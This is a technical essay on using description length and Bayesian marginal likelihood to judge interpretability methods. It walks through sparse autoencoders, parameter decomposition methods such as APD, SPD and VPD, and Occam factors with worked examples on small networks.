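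*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark with known features, found a similar conflict between reconstruction error and feature quality. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn small dictionaries nested inside larger ones, matched the true features best but reconstructed the activations poorly. The paper notes that the same pattern had appeared in tests on language models. If the description length includes the bits needed to correct the reconstruction, it may be longer for these SAEs than for SAEs with worse features.

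### Counting all four costs

Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, included both the errors and the dictionary in their comparison. They tested whether concepts in DINOv3, a vision model, are better described by single directions or by blocks of directions that turn on together. To decide how much error to allow, they rounded DINOv3's activations more and more coarsely until performance on other tasks suffered. Classifying images and marking out objects worked until only about 80% of the variance was left, while estimating depth needed about 90%. They then added up the bits needed to name the active blocks, state their values, correct the remaining error and transmit the dictionary, spreading the dictionary's bits over all the tokens.

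Blocks had shorter descriptions than ordinary SAEs at every width and sparsity tested, and blocks of two to four directions were usually the shortest. Much of the saving comes from identifying which directions are active. Picking 64 active directions out of 32,768 takes about 664 bits, but picking 16 blocks of four from the same 32,768 takes about 164. As with the animal tree, part of this saving comes from the assumptions built into the code. If the active entries of an ordinary SAE always came in the same groups of four, a sender who used that pattern could identify them just as briefly.

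The blocks also did better on tests that don't measure description length. A single block detected object classes better than a single SAE entry did. In InceptionV1, an older vision model with units that respond to curves, each SAE entry covered a narrow range of orientations, while one block covered the full circle. This supports the idea that the circle of orientations is one feature that SAEs split, and here the shorter description agrees with the more natural account.

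Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on a language model. Ayonrinde and colleagues' GPT-2 figures compare one existing dictionary with two extremes that no one would use, and Mencattini and colleagues measure length by L0. A proper test would train dictionaries of many widths and sparsities on one layer, include the bits needed to encode the errors and the dictionary in each description length, and check whether the dictionary with the shortest description predicts the effects of interventions better than the sparsest one. It would also have to vary choices that may affect the result, such as the number of bits per value and whether the tolerance applies to the activations or to the model's predictions. Even a clear success would not explain how the network's weights compute the activations, because the dictionary describes only the activations.

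## Can the shortest description divide a network's weights into mechanisms?

Some researchers try to divide a network's weights, rather than its activations, again by looking for the shortest description. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to toy networks in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, and later work has extended it to a small language model.

We can write all of a network's weights as one long list of numbers, $\theta$. Braun and colleagues try to split $\theta$ into parameter components, lists of the same length that add up to $\theta$, so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. In their example, a network might store the fact that the sky is blue across many units in several layers, but they expect a single direction in the space of weights to hold it. Removing that direction should change nothing on inputs that don't involve the fact.

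We can try this by hand on the four-unit XOR network, whose output is $h_1 + h_2 + h_3 - 2h_4$. Let each unit's weights be one component.

| Input | Output | Components the output needs |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | none |
| (0,1) | 2 | $h_2$, $h_3$ |
| (1,0) | 2 | $h_1$, $h_3$ |
| (1,1) | 0 | $h_3$, $h_4$ |

Unlike with circuits, we don't have to choose between the network's two routes, because the components must add up to all the weights. The two routes tie again only if we compare the answers we read off the outputs instead of the exact outputs. On (1,0), either $h_1$ or $h_3$ would then be enough.

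The last row depends on what "needs" means. On (1,1), $h_3$ adds 2 and $h_4$ subtracts 2, so removing both leaves the output at 0, but removing only one changes it. If the output only has to stay the same when we remove all the unneeded components together, the network needs one component per input on average. If it has to stay the same when we remove any combination of them, the network needs 1.5 on average. The longer description is the right one here, because the network does compute two numbers and cancel them.

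### The bits behind the three losses

Braun and colleagues call their method Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD). It trains the components with three losses, which are quantities that training pushes down. The first is a form of faithfulness that compares weights:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{faithfulness}} = \sum_{l,i,j}\Big(\theta_{l,i,j} - \sum_{c=1}^{C} P_{c,l,i,j}\Big)^2$$

Here $P_c$ is one of $C$ components, $l$ numbers the weight matrices, and $i$ and $j$ number their rows and columns.

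The second loss is for minimality. For each input $x$, APD uses gradients to estimate how strongly each component affects the output. It then adds up the $k$ components with the largest estimated effects to get $\kappa(x)$, and runs the network again with only those weights. The loss is the distance $D$ between the two outputs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{minimality}} = D\big(f(x\mid\theta),\; f(x\mid\kappa(x))\big)$$

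The third loss is for simplicity, and it penalises rank. A rank-one matrix reads a single number off the activations it receives and writes it out along a single direction. A matrix of rank $r$ has $r$ such channels. Because rank changes only in whole steps, training can't reduce it gradually, so APD penalises the strengths of the channels, known as singular values:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{simplicity}} = \sum_{c\ \text{active}}\ \sum_{l,m} |\lambda_{c,l,m}|^{p}$$

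where $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ is the $m$-th singular value of component $c$ in matrix $l$. With $p$ below 1, it pays to have a few strong channels and let the rest go to zero.

Braun and colleagues derive the last two losses from a code. Suppose every component has rank one. For each input, the sender lists the active components, using $\log_2 C$ bits to name each one and $\alpha$ bits to state how strongly it affects the output. Two components that are nearly always active together would take $2\log_2 C + 2\alpha$ bits. If the sender treats them as one component of rank two, a single name is enough, and they take $\log_2 C + 2\alpha$. For components of any rank, the description length for input $x$ is

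$$\sum_{c\ \text{active on}\ x}\Big(\log_2 C + \alpha \sum_{l}\operatorname{rank}(P_{c,l})\Big)$$

The number $\alpha$ controls how finely the method divides the network. As $\alpha$ grows, all the components break up into rank-one pieces. At zero, they merge into a single component, the original network. Braun and colleagues treat $\alpha$ as a setting to tune. If it were only the precision of a stated effect, a researcher could calculate how many bits that precision needs.

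APD also fixes the average number of active components in advance and reduces the remaining error, rather than minimising this length directly. The length leaves out the description of the components themselves, which the sender would have to transmit at least once.

### Toy networks with known mechanisms

Braun and colleagues first tested APD on a network that compresses five inputs into two hidden values and is trained to reconstruct them, computing $\hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$. Each input has its own column in $W$, and the inputs are rarely active together, so they expected one component per column. APD found components that pointed almost exactly along the columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998 (1 means the same direction), but were about 11% too short. In a version with 40 inputs and ten hidden values, the cosine similarity was 0.996 and the components were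 6.5% too short. Standard matrix factorisations such as singular value decomposition could not have found all five columns, because they return at most as many parts as the rank of $W$, which is two here.

The second network computes $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs with only 50 hidden units, so the functions have to share units. APD started with 130 components and ended with one for each of the 100 functions. Removing a random half of the components, except those responsible for the active inputs, usually changed the output little. Some components also computed part of a second function, and how often this happened depended on $k$, the average number of active components. Each input was active 1% of the time, so about one function was in use at once. At $k = 1.28$, APD spread some functions over several components, while at $k = 1$, more components computed two whole functions.

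The third network divides its 50 units between two layers. APD again found components for individual functions, spanning both layers, but more of them held two functions. Rank may be part of the difficulty, because it is defined one matrix at a time. A computation spread over two layers can have a higher total rank than the same computation in one layer, so a low-rank criterion partly measures how the network is laid out. Braun and colleagues would like a measure that ignores the layout but have only a speculative candidate.

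These results mainly show that training can find the components the researchers had in mind. In the first network, Braun and colleagues take the columns of $W$ to be the true mechanisms because the columns add up to $W$, few of them matter on any input and each has rank one. APD optimises these same criteria, so the test can't show that they pick out real mechanisms. A fourth network, whose weights the team wrote by hand with separate units for each of four functions, gives more independent evidence. APD recovered the four functions roughly but put some weights in the wrong component, and the published result is the best of many runs.

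### Removing the unneeded parts in any combination

APD stores every component as a full copy of the network, which is too expensive for anything large. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, instead split each weight matrix into rank-one subcomponents, which researchers can group into components later. Their method (SPD) also drops the fixed $k$. Small trained networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance $g$, a number between 0 and 1, on each input. Training then multiplies the subcomponent by a mask

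$$m = g + (1-g)\,r$$

where $r$ is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with $g = 1$ always stays whole, and one with $g = 0$ can end up anywhere between absent and whole. The network's output has to stay the same, while a penalty pushes every $g$ towards zero. SPD recovered the expected mechanisms in all three kinds of trained toy network and in two harder ones that had defeated APD, and its components no longer came out too short.

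*Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), a follow-up to APD and SPD, describes a method of this kind that looks for sparsely active directions in weight space by reconstructing the network's gradients on individual examples rather than its weights.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended SPD to a whole language model with adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). VPD keeps the rank-one subcomponents and the random masks, and adds masks chosen to cause the largest error. The error under random masks is an average, so a low value can hide particular combinations that change the output badly. To find the added masks, an optimiser repeatedly adjusts the values of $r$ to make the output worse, and training then reduces the resulting error.

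They explain why any of this is necessary with a fake decomposition. It has one made-up component for each training input, which reproduces the network's output on that input and is built without looking inside the network. One leftover component, marked as never important, makes the total equal the real weights. Each input then needs only one component, so its description is as short as possible. This decomposition is a lookup table, like the unrestricted alignment map, but it passes if the test removes all the unimportant components at once. It fails when the test lets some of the made-up components back in, because they interfere with one another.

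The stricter test also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of components explains the network on one input and another set explains it on a second, the two sets together should give the right output on both. Without this property, short explanations of the network on each input would not combine into an explanation of the whole network.

### Frequency as a measure of simplicity

Rank one alone does not keep a subcomponent simple. Suppose two unrelated mechanisms read the same direction $v$ but write to different directions $u_1$ and $u_2$, and the network uses them on different inputs. Their sum is

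$$u_1 v^\top + u_2 v^\top = (u_1 + u_2)\,v^\top$$

which also has rank one. The merged subcomponent is important whenever either mechanism is, so merging them doesn't change the number of active subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in practice, where one subcomponent sometimes took part in two unrelated computations.

VPD therefore adds a penalty on subcomponents that are important often. If $s_c$ is the number of tokens in a batch of $N$ on which subcomponent $c$ is important, and every importance is 0 or 1, the penalty is

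$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c)$$

In a batch of 1,024 tokens, a subcomponent that is important on 512 of them adds 4.5. Splitting it into two subcomponents that are each important on 256 tokens now reduces that to 4.0 in total.

The logarithm has a motive from information theory. Rounding a subcomponent's weights to $b$ bits leaves an error that shrinks like $2^{-b}$. The error harms the output only on tokens where the subcomponent is important, so the total harm grows with $s_c$. To keep it below a fixed limit, the sender needs

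$$b_c > \frac{1}{n}\log_2 s_c + \text{constant}$$

bits per weight, where $n$ is the power with which the harm grows as the rounding error grows. If the harm grows with the square of the error, a subcomponent used on four times as many tokens needs one more bit per weight. The derivation assumes that rounding harms every subcomponent's output in the same way, and Bushnaq and colleagues say that they arrived at the penalty largely by trial and error.

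I would add that the derivation gives $\log_2 s_c$ bits per weight, while the penalty multiplies this by $s_c$, so it counts the weights again on every token that uses them. If the sender transmitted each subcomponent only once, as in an ordinary two-part code, the merged subcomponent in the example would take $9/n$ bits per weight plus the constant, and the two separate ones would take $16/n$ plus twice the constant. The same argument about precision therefore favours merging under the two-part code and splitting under the code that the penalty implies.

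### Grouping subcomponents into mechanisms

Each subcomponent lies in a single weight matrix, but a mechanism may need several. Bushnaq and colleagues group them by minimising a description length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MDL}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i)$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of tokens on which at least one member of group $i$ is important, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in group $i$. The two terms correspond to two imagined receivers. One already has the dictionary of groups and needs only the names of the active ones. The other gets the description of a single token in isolation, so the sender has to include the weights. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much this other receiver counts.

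The search begins with every subcomponent in its own group and merges two groups at a time. It usually chooses one of the merges that give the shortest description, with some randomness so that it doesn't get stuck. It continues until one group remains, then goes back to the point where merging stopped shortening the description.

For two rank-one subcomponents that are important equally often, merging shortens the description if

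$$\alpha < \frac{q}{1-q}\cdot\frac{\log_2 k}{2}$$

where $q$ is the share of one's important tokens on which the other is important too. With 10,000 groups, an $\alpha$ of 1 merges pairs that coincide on more than about 13% of these tokens. An $\alpha$ of 8 requires 55%, and an $\alpha$ of 50 requires 88%. Choosing $\alpha$ is thus much the same as deciding beforehand how often two subcomponents must coincide to count as one mechanism. Bushnaq and colleagues did not search carefully for a good value, and they rarely used the groups because most single subcomponents were already interpretable. The method also compares importance only at the same token, so it can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different places in a text.

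### A language model with 67 million parameters

For the main experiment, Bushnaq and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters on ordinary text. They decomposed 24 of its matrices, which hold about 28 million weights. They allowed VPD up to 38,912 subcomponents, and it used about 10,000. On average, 205 were important for a given token.

The 205 subcomponents that describe one token contain between 0.3 and 0.8 million numbers, depending on which matrices they come from. That is 1% to 3% as many as the original matrices contain. But all 10,000 subcomponents together contain between 15 and 38 million numbers, so the decomposition of the whole network is not clearly shorter than the network's weights.

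The short descriptions also lose accuracy. The table shows the network's text-prediction loss (lower is better) when it uses different parts of the decomposition. The last column shows the point in training at which the original network predicted equally well.

| Weights in use | Loss | Equivalent point in training |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
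| Important ones, plus random fractions of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
| Important ones only | 2.94 | 12% |

Even the full set of subcomponents performs slightly worse than the original network, because it leaves out a small part of each matrix. The network does better with random fractions of the unimportant subcomponents than with none, so they still contribute something.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict an MLP block's output from its input. They replaced all four MLP blocks at once. When they trained each method in its usual way, VPD lost less accuracy at a given sparsity, whether they measured sparsity by active parts per matrix, active parts per block or the number of parameters involved. But VPD trains on the network's final output, while transcoders normally train to match each layer's activations. When the team trained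 the transcoders on the final output too, VPD's advantage disappeared. With 16 active entries per layer, the best transcoders raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

Those transcoders did well only on the kind of activations they were trained on. Some were trained on the original activations and others on activations that already contained errors from earlier replacements. Testing them on the other kind made their losses 3 to 20 times as large, while VPD's stayed between 0.32 and 0.42. The transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for particular errors, which lowers the loss without describing the network any better.

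VPD also seems to avoid feature splitting. When the team varied its capacity from half to four times that of the main run, the number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their capacity. (This count uses a different definition of "in use" from the one that gave 10,000.) This stability is expected, because if VPD split one mechanism into many narrow copies, the masks would switch several copies on together and distort the output.

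A second test of splitting is less convincing. It counted two entries as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the entries in a small transcoder, 57% had more than one match in a larger one, compared with 2.7% for VPD. But among VPD runs that differed only in their random seed, the best match for the directions that subcomponents write to had an average cosine similarity of 0.48, compared with 0.81 for transcoders trained in the usual way. Many of VPD's subcomponents may therefore have had no match in the larger run, which could also explain the 2.7%.

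VPD's results on attention are better evidence that it finds real parts. A researcher analyzing the model head by head would assign previous-token attention to one head in the second layer. VPD instead found a pair of subcomponents that produces this behavior in several heads. Removing one of the pair greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing any other subcomponent of the same matrix had little effect.

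### How much damage can the unimportant parts do?

The team also attacked the finished decomposition, using an optimiser to find the masks that most changed the network's predictions. The optimiser could alter only what VPD had marked as unimportant. The team measured the change by the KL divergence between the original and masked networks' predictions, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

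| Optimisation steps | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 20 steps, the masked network still produced text that made some sense. The later figures mean that some combinations of supposedly unimportant weights change the output drastically, so the decomposition does not satisfy VPD's starting definition of importance.

Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to withstand every attack. Networks seem to pack more mechanisms into a layer than it has units, and each idle mechanism adds a little noise. Suppose 100 idle mechanisms each add or subtract 0.01. They mostly cancel, leaving a total of around 0.1 in either direction. An attacker who removes only the negative ones raises the total to about 0.5, even though the network wasn't using any of them. The team therefore made the attacker use the same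 masks on every text in a batch, which makes it harder to exploit the noise on a single text.

But the figures in the table already include that restriction, so the collapse at 320 steps is hard to attribute to noise on individual texts. An attacker with that many steps might still tune its masks to the 128 texts in the batch. Bushnaq and colleagues expect that better training could make decompositions much more robust. They have no general answer to how robust a decomposition needs to be, but suggest considering which ablations researchers would realistically perform, and on which texts.

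### Short weights and short computations

A list of 205 subcomponents identifies the weights that mattered for a token but doesn't explain what the network computed with them. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that the description length of the weights in use is only a proxy for the description length of the computation. They also say they have no general measure of how simple a subcomponent is, and no reason to think rank and frequency are the best substitutes.

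It is easy to construct a case where the two lengths come apart. Suppose an MLP block reads one number $a$ from its input and returns

$$y = \sum_i c_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(u_i a + b_i)$$

The weights $u_i$ belong to one rank-one matrix and the weights $c_i$ to another. If only two units take part, $y$ might rise to a peak and fall again as $a$ increases. If 3,072 units take part, as many as each MLP block of the language model has, $y$ can be a jagged curve with 3,072 corners, enough to store a long table of memorised values. Both versions have the same rank, and they get the same frequency penalty if the network uses them on the same tokens. But a person could describe the first in a sentence, and might need thousands of numbers for the second. APD and SPD don't decompose the constants $b_i$, although these help to determine where the corners fall.

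The subcomponents can also interact wherever activations pass through a nonlinear function, so the joint effect of two subcomponents can differ from the sum of their separate effects. The 205 active subcomponents form over 20,000 pairs. Bushnaq and colleagues used gradients to trace how strongly subcomponents influence one another on particular sentences. They see the resulting graphs as showing how information flows, but say they have not yet explained the computation itself. Their preliminary look at the MLP blocks suggested that the interactions are simpler than the worst case, but they consider this far from definitive.

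A short list of weights also leaves out mechanisms that are somewhat involved in producing the output, as Bushnaq and colleagues concede, so the description is only "mostly mechanistically faithful". They think the omission is usually worthwhile, because it makes the description much shorter and rarely affects its predictions. They propose training the importance function to rank subcomponents by how much accuracy each one adds. A researcher could then choose a description of any length, from a few subcomponents to enough of them to recover the network's full performance.

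## What does a Bayesian Occam factor add?

Under the rules so far, someone has to decide how much size matters, by setting a penalty or choosing a code. Bayesian statistics has no separate term for the size of a hypothesis. Instead, a hypothesis that could have fitted many different results spreads its probability across them, leaving less for the results that occurred.

### Averaging instead of fitting

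Suppose hypothesis $H$ has a free parameter $w$. We could measure how well $H$ predicted the data $D$ by picking the best value of $w$ and computing the probability of the data at that value. Or we could average that probability over all the values $w$ might have had, weighting each by how plausible it was beforehand. The average is the marginal likelihood, which many authors call the evidence:

$$P(D \mid H) = \int P(D \mid w, H)\,P(w \mid H)\,dw$$

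The weighting $P(w \mid H)$ is the prior over $w$. To compare two hypotheses, we multiply the odds we gave them beforehand by the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, known as the Bayes factor:

$$\frac{P(H_1 \mid D)}{P(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{P(H_1)}{P(H_2)} \times \frac{P(D \mid H_1)}{P(D \mid H_2)}$$

MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, uses the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11. The rule "add 4" reproduces it exactly, and so does a cubic rule that computes the next number from the last one, $x$, as $-x^3/11 + 9x^2/11 + 23/11$. MacKay lets the first number and the step of the adding rule be any whole numbers from −50 to 50. Only one pair gives the observed sequence, so the sequence has probability $1/101^2$ under the adding rule, about one in 10,000. The cubic rule has three fractions to set, with numerators from −50 to 50 and denominators from 1 to 50, and the probability comes to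 about $2.5 \times 10^{-12}$. If the two kinds of rule were equally likely at first, the odds are now about 40 million to one for adding. Other ranges would change the figure, as MacKay notes, but the cubic rule would still be penalized for having more numbers to set.

### Best fit times Occam factor

With a reasonable amount of data, the quantity inside the integral usually has one sharp peak as $w$ varies, at some value $\hat w$. If the peak has the shape of a Gaussian bell curve with standard deviation $s$, its area is its height times $s\sqrt{2\pi}$, so

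$$P(D \mid H) \;\approx\; \underbrace{P(D \mid \hat w, H)}_{\text{best-fit likelihood}} \times \underbrace{P(\hat w \mid H)\; s\sqrt{2\pi}}_{\text{Occam factor}}$$

If the prior is flat over a range of width $R$, $P(\hat w \mid H)$ is $1/R$ and the Occam factor is $s\sqrt{2\pi}/R$, roughly the share of the range that is still plausible given the data. MacKay pictures $H$ as a set of separate submodels, only one of which survives the data, and the Occam factor as one over the number of submodels. With several parameters, the width of the peak is determined by a matrix $A$, which measures how sharply the log posterior curves at its peak in each direction, and the factor becomes $P(\hat w \mid H)\,\det(A/2\pi)^{-1/2}$.

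The Occam factor shrinks with every parameter the data constrain, and it shrinks more when the fit requires a precise value. ARC's surprise accounting applied a similar penalty of 11 bits for each pair of coefficients that had to agree to one part in 2,048, which corresponds to an Occam factor of 1/2,048.

The Occam factor can be defined exactly, without assuming that the posterior is Gaussian. Llorente, Martino and colleagues (2020), in *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing*, define it as the marginal likelihood divided by the best-fit likelihood. Rougier and Priebe (2019), in *The exact form of the 'Ockham factor' in model selection*, use the ratio of posterior to prior density at the fitted parameter value, and call the logarithm of this ratio the model's flexibility. The log marginal likelihood is then the log-likelihood at the fitted value minus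 the flexibility. With a flat prior, both definitions give the same Occam factor.

### Eighteen successes in twenty interventions

Suppose a researcher runs 20 interventions on a network and an explanation predicts 18 of the outcomes correctly. Hypothesis $H_1$ fixes the explanation's success rate at 0.95. Hypothesis $H_2$ leaves the rate free, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible. The probability of 18 successes at rate $p$ is $190\,p^{18}(1-p)^2$, which is highest at $p = 0.9$.

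| Hypothesis | Best-fit likelihood | Occam factor | Marginal likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| $H_1$: rate is 0.95 | 0.189 | 1 | 0.189 |
| $H_2$: any rate from 0 to 1 | 0.285 | 0.17 | 0.048 |
| $H_2$ with rates from 0.8 to 1 only | 0.285 | 0.69 | 0.196 |

At its best fit, $H_2$ has 1.5 times the likelihood of $H_1$, but its marginal likelihood is only 1/21, because a flat prior makes all 21 possible counts equally likely. $H_1$ is therefore ahead by about 4 to 1. The Gaussian formula gives an Occam factor of 0.168 for $H_2$, against the exact 0.167. If we narrow the prior of $H_2$ to rates between 0.8 and 1, the ratio falls to 0.96 and the two hypotheses are nearly tied.

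The second and third rows describe the same network and the same 20 interventions. Our average estimate of the success rate rises only from 0.86 to 0.89, but the marginal likelihood quadruples. Llorente and colleagues stress this sensitivity. By choosing the prior, one can place the marginal likelihood anywhere between the worst and the best fit that the hypothesis allows. A success rate must lie between 0 and 1, but if a parameter can be any real number, we can make its Occam factor as small as we like by widening the prior's range. A flat prior over all real numbers leaves the marginal likelihood undefined, although it may be harmless for estimating the parameter itself.

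More data can make the choice of prior matter less. With 180 successes in 200 interventions, $H_2$ is ahead of $H_1$ by about 3 to 1 under the wide prior and 16 to 1 under the narrow one. The two priors still differ by a factor of five, but $H_1$ now fits badly enough that $H_2$ leads under both. With 20 interventions, the answer depends on what the researcher believed about the success rate. The narrow range counts only if the researcher had a reason for it before the experiment. A researcher who picks it after seeing 18 successes has used the same data twice.

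### The same numbers in bits

Since a probability $P$ corresponds to a code of $-\log_2 P$ bits, a marginal likelihood is also a description length. One particular order of 18 successes and 2 failures takes 9.98 bits under $H_1$ and 11.96 bits under $H_2$ with the wide prior. Of those 11.96 bits, 9.38 come from the best fit and 2.58 from the Occam factor. The earlier code for an account's errors, which sends their number and then their positions, also takes $\log_2 21 + \log_2 190 \approx 11.96$ bits for 2 errors in 20, so using that code amounts to assuming a flat prior over error rates.

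MacKay shows that a two-part code gives nearly the same result if the sender states each parameter only as precisely as the data justify. The length of the parameter message is then almost exactly the negative log of the Occam factor. He concludes that MDL has no apparent advantage over working with probabilities directly, although he finds it useful for teaching and for thinking about priors.

The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is a cruder approximation. It keeps only the terms that grow with the number of data points $n$:

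$$\log P(D \mid H) \approx \log P(D \mid \hat w, H) - \frac{k}{2}\log n$$

where $k$ is the number of free parameters. This comes from the Gaussian formula, because the width of a peak typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, and so does the Occam factor for each parameter. In the example, BIC replaces the Occam factor of $H_2$ with $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, and puts $H_1$ ahead by 3 to 1. It gives the same 3 to 1 when we narrow the prior, since the prior does not appear in it. Rougier and Priebe work out the difference for linear models with Gaussian noise. The BIC penalty and the flexibility grow at the same rate, but the gap between them settles at a constant that depends on the prior and the noise, and they warn against replacing one with the other even there.

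### What a comparison of mechanisms would need

The 18-of-20 example compared two claims about one explanation's reliability. Comparing rival mechanisms takes more preparation, because they must first be tested on the same data. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025), which measures faithfulness with IIA, notes that the theory of causal abstraction does not specify which interventions to evaluate. Researchers usually choose different interventions for each explanation. In the four-unit XOR network, the swaps that tested the lone-1 algorithm changed $h_1$ and $h_2$, while those that tested "at least one, but not both" changed $h_3$ and $h_4$. The two algorithms' scores, and the bit counts based on them, therefore come from different experiments.

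We can fix this by pooling all 64 single-unit swaps and taking each account to imply that the units it leaves out have no effect on the answer. The lone-1 account then predicts 50 of the swaps correctly, and its rival predicts 58.

We need a noise model to turn these scores into probabilities, even though the network is deterministic, because otherwise a single wrong prediction would rule an account out. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains language models to identify hidden logic circuits by asking questions, and its Bayesian reasoner assumes a 1% error rate. The table shows the odds in favour of "at least one, but not both" on the 64 swaps for three assumed error rates.

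| Assumed error rate | Odds over the lone-1 account |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 1% | $9 \times 10^{15}$ to 1 |
| Fixed at 10% | 43 million to 1 |
| Free, flat prior from 0 to 1 | 640,000 to 1 |

The ranking stays the same, but the odds vary enormously, and they always favour an account that covers only one of the network's two routes. The odds also treat the swaps as independent trials. Running every swap a second time would square the fixed-rate odds, even though a deterministic network would give the same answers and so add no new evidence.

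A Bayes factor compares only the hypotheses it is given, so it cannot show that one of them is right. Often there are very few. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) observes that the standard workflow averages over all examples of a task and returns one circuit, without checking whether the model handles every example in the same way. To check this, a Bayesian comparison would need at least one hypothesis with two mechanisms.

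Prior odds matter most when accounts differ greatly in length. The XOR network's own formula gets all 64 swaps right. With the error rate free, its marginal likelihood is 75 million times that of "at least one, but not both", an advantage of about 26 bits. If the two are equally plausible beforehand, the formula is strongly favored. But the code from the earlier comparison took 104 bits to state the weights and 24 to state the shorter account with its map. A prior based on those lengths makes the shorter account $2^{80}$ times as plausible, so it is still ahead by about 54 bits after the evidence is counted.

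The Bayesian comparison still needs a prior over alignment maps. The Occam factor is the fraction of that prior that fits the data, and the resulting penalty in bits can be far smaller than the length of the map written out in full. The lookup table for the lone-1 algorithm has four rows of activations that the network never produces by itself, which take 128 bits to write out at 8 bits per number. But the 32 swaps reach only three of those rows, and they just need to lead to the right answer. If a row is equally likely to lead to 0 or to 1, one table in eight passes, which corresponds to 3 bits. The table for the rival algorithm also has three such rows, so it gets the same factor. The calculation therefore penalizes the flexibility of an unrestricted map but leaves the two algorithms tied. Applying it to a rotation with hundreds of thousands of parameters would require defining a prior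 over rotations and estimating how much of it passes the test.

A brief search found no published comparison of circuits or alignment maps by marginal likelihood. In the nearest application, *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (Immer, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2021) treats a set of activations together with a family of probes as one hypothesis about linguistic labels. For each set of activations, it selects the probe type, linear or non-linear, and the regularisation strength that give the highest marginal likelihood. Across 28 tasks, random activations never beat trained ones. A linear probe was enough for the random activations, while a non-linear one was sometimes better for BERT. On some tasks about word forms, the older fastText word vectors beat BERT. Like a probe's description length, the marginal likelihood does not show whether the network uses the property.

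Even a full Bayesian calculation would not break every tie. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, none of the candidate circuits has free parameters, so only their prior probabilities could separate those that agree with the answers so far. The priors are equal, so these circuits end up equally probable.

### Why parameter counts mislead for networks

For small models with a single sharp peak, the number of parameters is a fair guide to the Occam factor. Neural networks violate both conditions. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) shows the effect of many peaks using data whose average is $\sin(w)$, with $w$ ranging from $-\alpha$ to $\alpha$. Because the sine repeats, widening the range adds more equally good values of $w$, so the true marginal likelihood stays about the same. The Gaussian formula counts only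 one peak, so its estimate keeps falling. A network also has many equivalent peaks, since swapping two hidden units along with their weights doesn't change what it computes.

A network may also have no bell-shaped peak around any one of its best settings. For example, a hidden unit with incoming weight $u$ and outgoing weight $v$ might add $uvx$ to the output of a network that doesn't need the unit. The resulting error is proportional to $(uv)^2$, which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the best settings form a cross instead of a point. If both weights range from 0 to 1, 5.6% of settings have $(uv)^2$ below 0.0001. For an ordinary error such as $u^2 + v^2$, the share is 0.008%, about 700 times smaller. The data therefore narrow the prior range far less than they would for two parameters with an ordinary error.

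Statisticians call such models singular, and Sumio Watanabe worked out their marginal likelihood. The negative log of the marginal likelihood, known as the free energy, is

$$-\log P(D \mid H) \approx nL + \lambda \log n$$

for large $n$, where $L$ is the average loss per data point at the best weights and $\lambda$ is the learning coefficient. It measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as we demand a smaller error, and that volume is roughly proportional to $\text{error}^{\lambda}$. In a regular model $\lambda$ is $k/2$, which gives BIC again. In a singular one it can be much lower. The unneeded unit has two weights and a $\lambda$ of 1/2, where BIC would use 1. (There is also a smaller correction in $\log\log n$.)

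If two units copy the input and only the sum of their outgoing weights matters, those two weights together have a $\lambda$ of 1/2, the same as a single weight. Counting parts doubles the penalty when a unit is duplicated, while the marginal likelihood penalises the pair about as much as one unit. MacKay (1991) had already proposed comparing network architectures by marginal likelihood, with an effective number of parameters that the data determine. But his calculation relied on the Gaussian approximation, which Rougier and Priebe expect to do even worse on today's heavily over-parameterised models.

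The learning coefficient doesn't rank explanations, though. It is defined for a region of weight space and the network's training data. "Lone 1" and "at least one, but not both" are two accounts of the same four-unit network with the same weights, so the learning coefficient is the same for both. An explanation has its own free choices, such as the algorithm, the map and the error rate, and its data are the network's responses to interventions. A low coefficient might suggest that a network has a simple mechanism, but connecting the two requires an argument about what training favours.

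### A poor guide to generalisation

Many researchers use the marginal likelihood to predict which trained model will do best on new data. Lotfi and colleagues argue that this is a mistake, because performance on new data depends on the model after learning. The marginal likelihood is the probability that a model would have produced the training data before learning from any of it. They show that the two can even be negatively correlated across trained network architectures.

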